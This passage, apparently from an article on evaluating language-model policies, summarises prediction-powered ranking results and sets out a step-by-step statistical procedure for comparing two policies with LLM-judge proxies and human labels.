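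In synthetic experiments, PP-Rank cut evaluation costs by up to 53% without losing precision. It also gave narrower intervals than human labels alone in tests built from real prompts, responses and judge scores. A live leaderboard may save less. But leaderboards still need more precision. In October 2026, the top model on Arena's mathematics leaderboard could have ranked anywhere from 1st to 29th.

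### A procedure for comparing methods on new prompts

The following steps apply to two finished policies, A and B, and use human annotators' judgments as the standard. If annotators cannot judge the responses well enough, experts or direct checks should supply the labels instead.

1. Define the set of prompts that the result should apply to, the standard that the labels should represent, and the smallest difference between A and B that would affect a decision. Draw the test prompts at random from that set, and keep them separate from any prompts used to choose checkpoints or settings.

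2. Have both policies respond to the same prompts, each with the generation settings it would have in use.

3. Choose a proxy that is as independent as possible of both methods' training. Fix its version, its instructions and the treatment of ties before looking at the results. If it is an LLM judge, run it on both orders of each pair.

4. Have people compare A with B on about 100 randomly chosen prompts, and calculate the correlation between their verdicts and the proxy's. Use this to plan the full sample. For example, with the correlation in the worked example and 5,000 proxy verdicts, the 780 human comparisons needed to detect a true win rate of 55% fall to about 610. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) comes with an R package for such calculations. If the correlation is near zero, drop the proxy and spend the whole budget on labels.

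5. Choose the remaining prompts for labelling at random. Hide which policy wrote each response and randomise the order. Have a second person judge some of the pairs to measure agreement.

6. Run the proxy on every prompt and compute A's win rate over B with tuned PPI. Report it with its confidence interval, next to the proxy's uncorrected win rate and the win rate from human labels alone. A large gap between the proxy's rate and the human one is a reason to distrust its scores on similar comparisons.

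7. If the interval includes 50%, report that the comparison did not separate the methods. Adding labels until the interval happens to exclude 50% makes a false result more likely, unless the analysis allows for repeated looks at the data.

8. Use a separate part of the budget to inspect responses that a stress test, a conflict score or a second evaluator has flagged. Keep these labels out of the average, or record each item's chance of selection and weight it accordingly. If they lead to changes in the proxy, collect a new random set of labels before using it to compare methods again.
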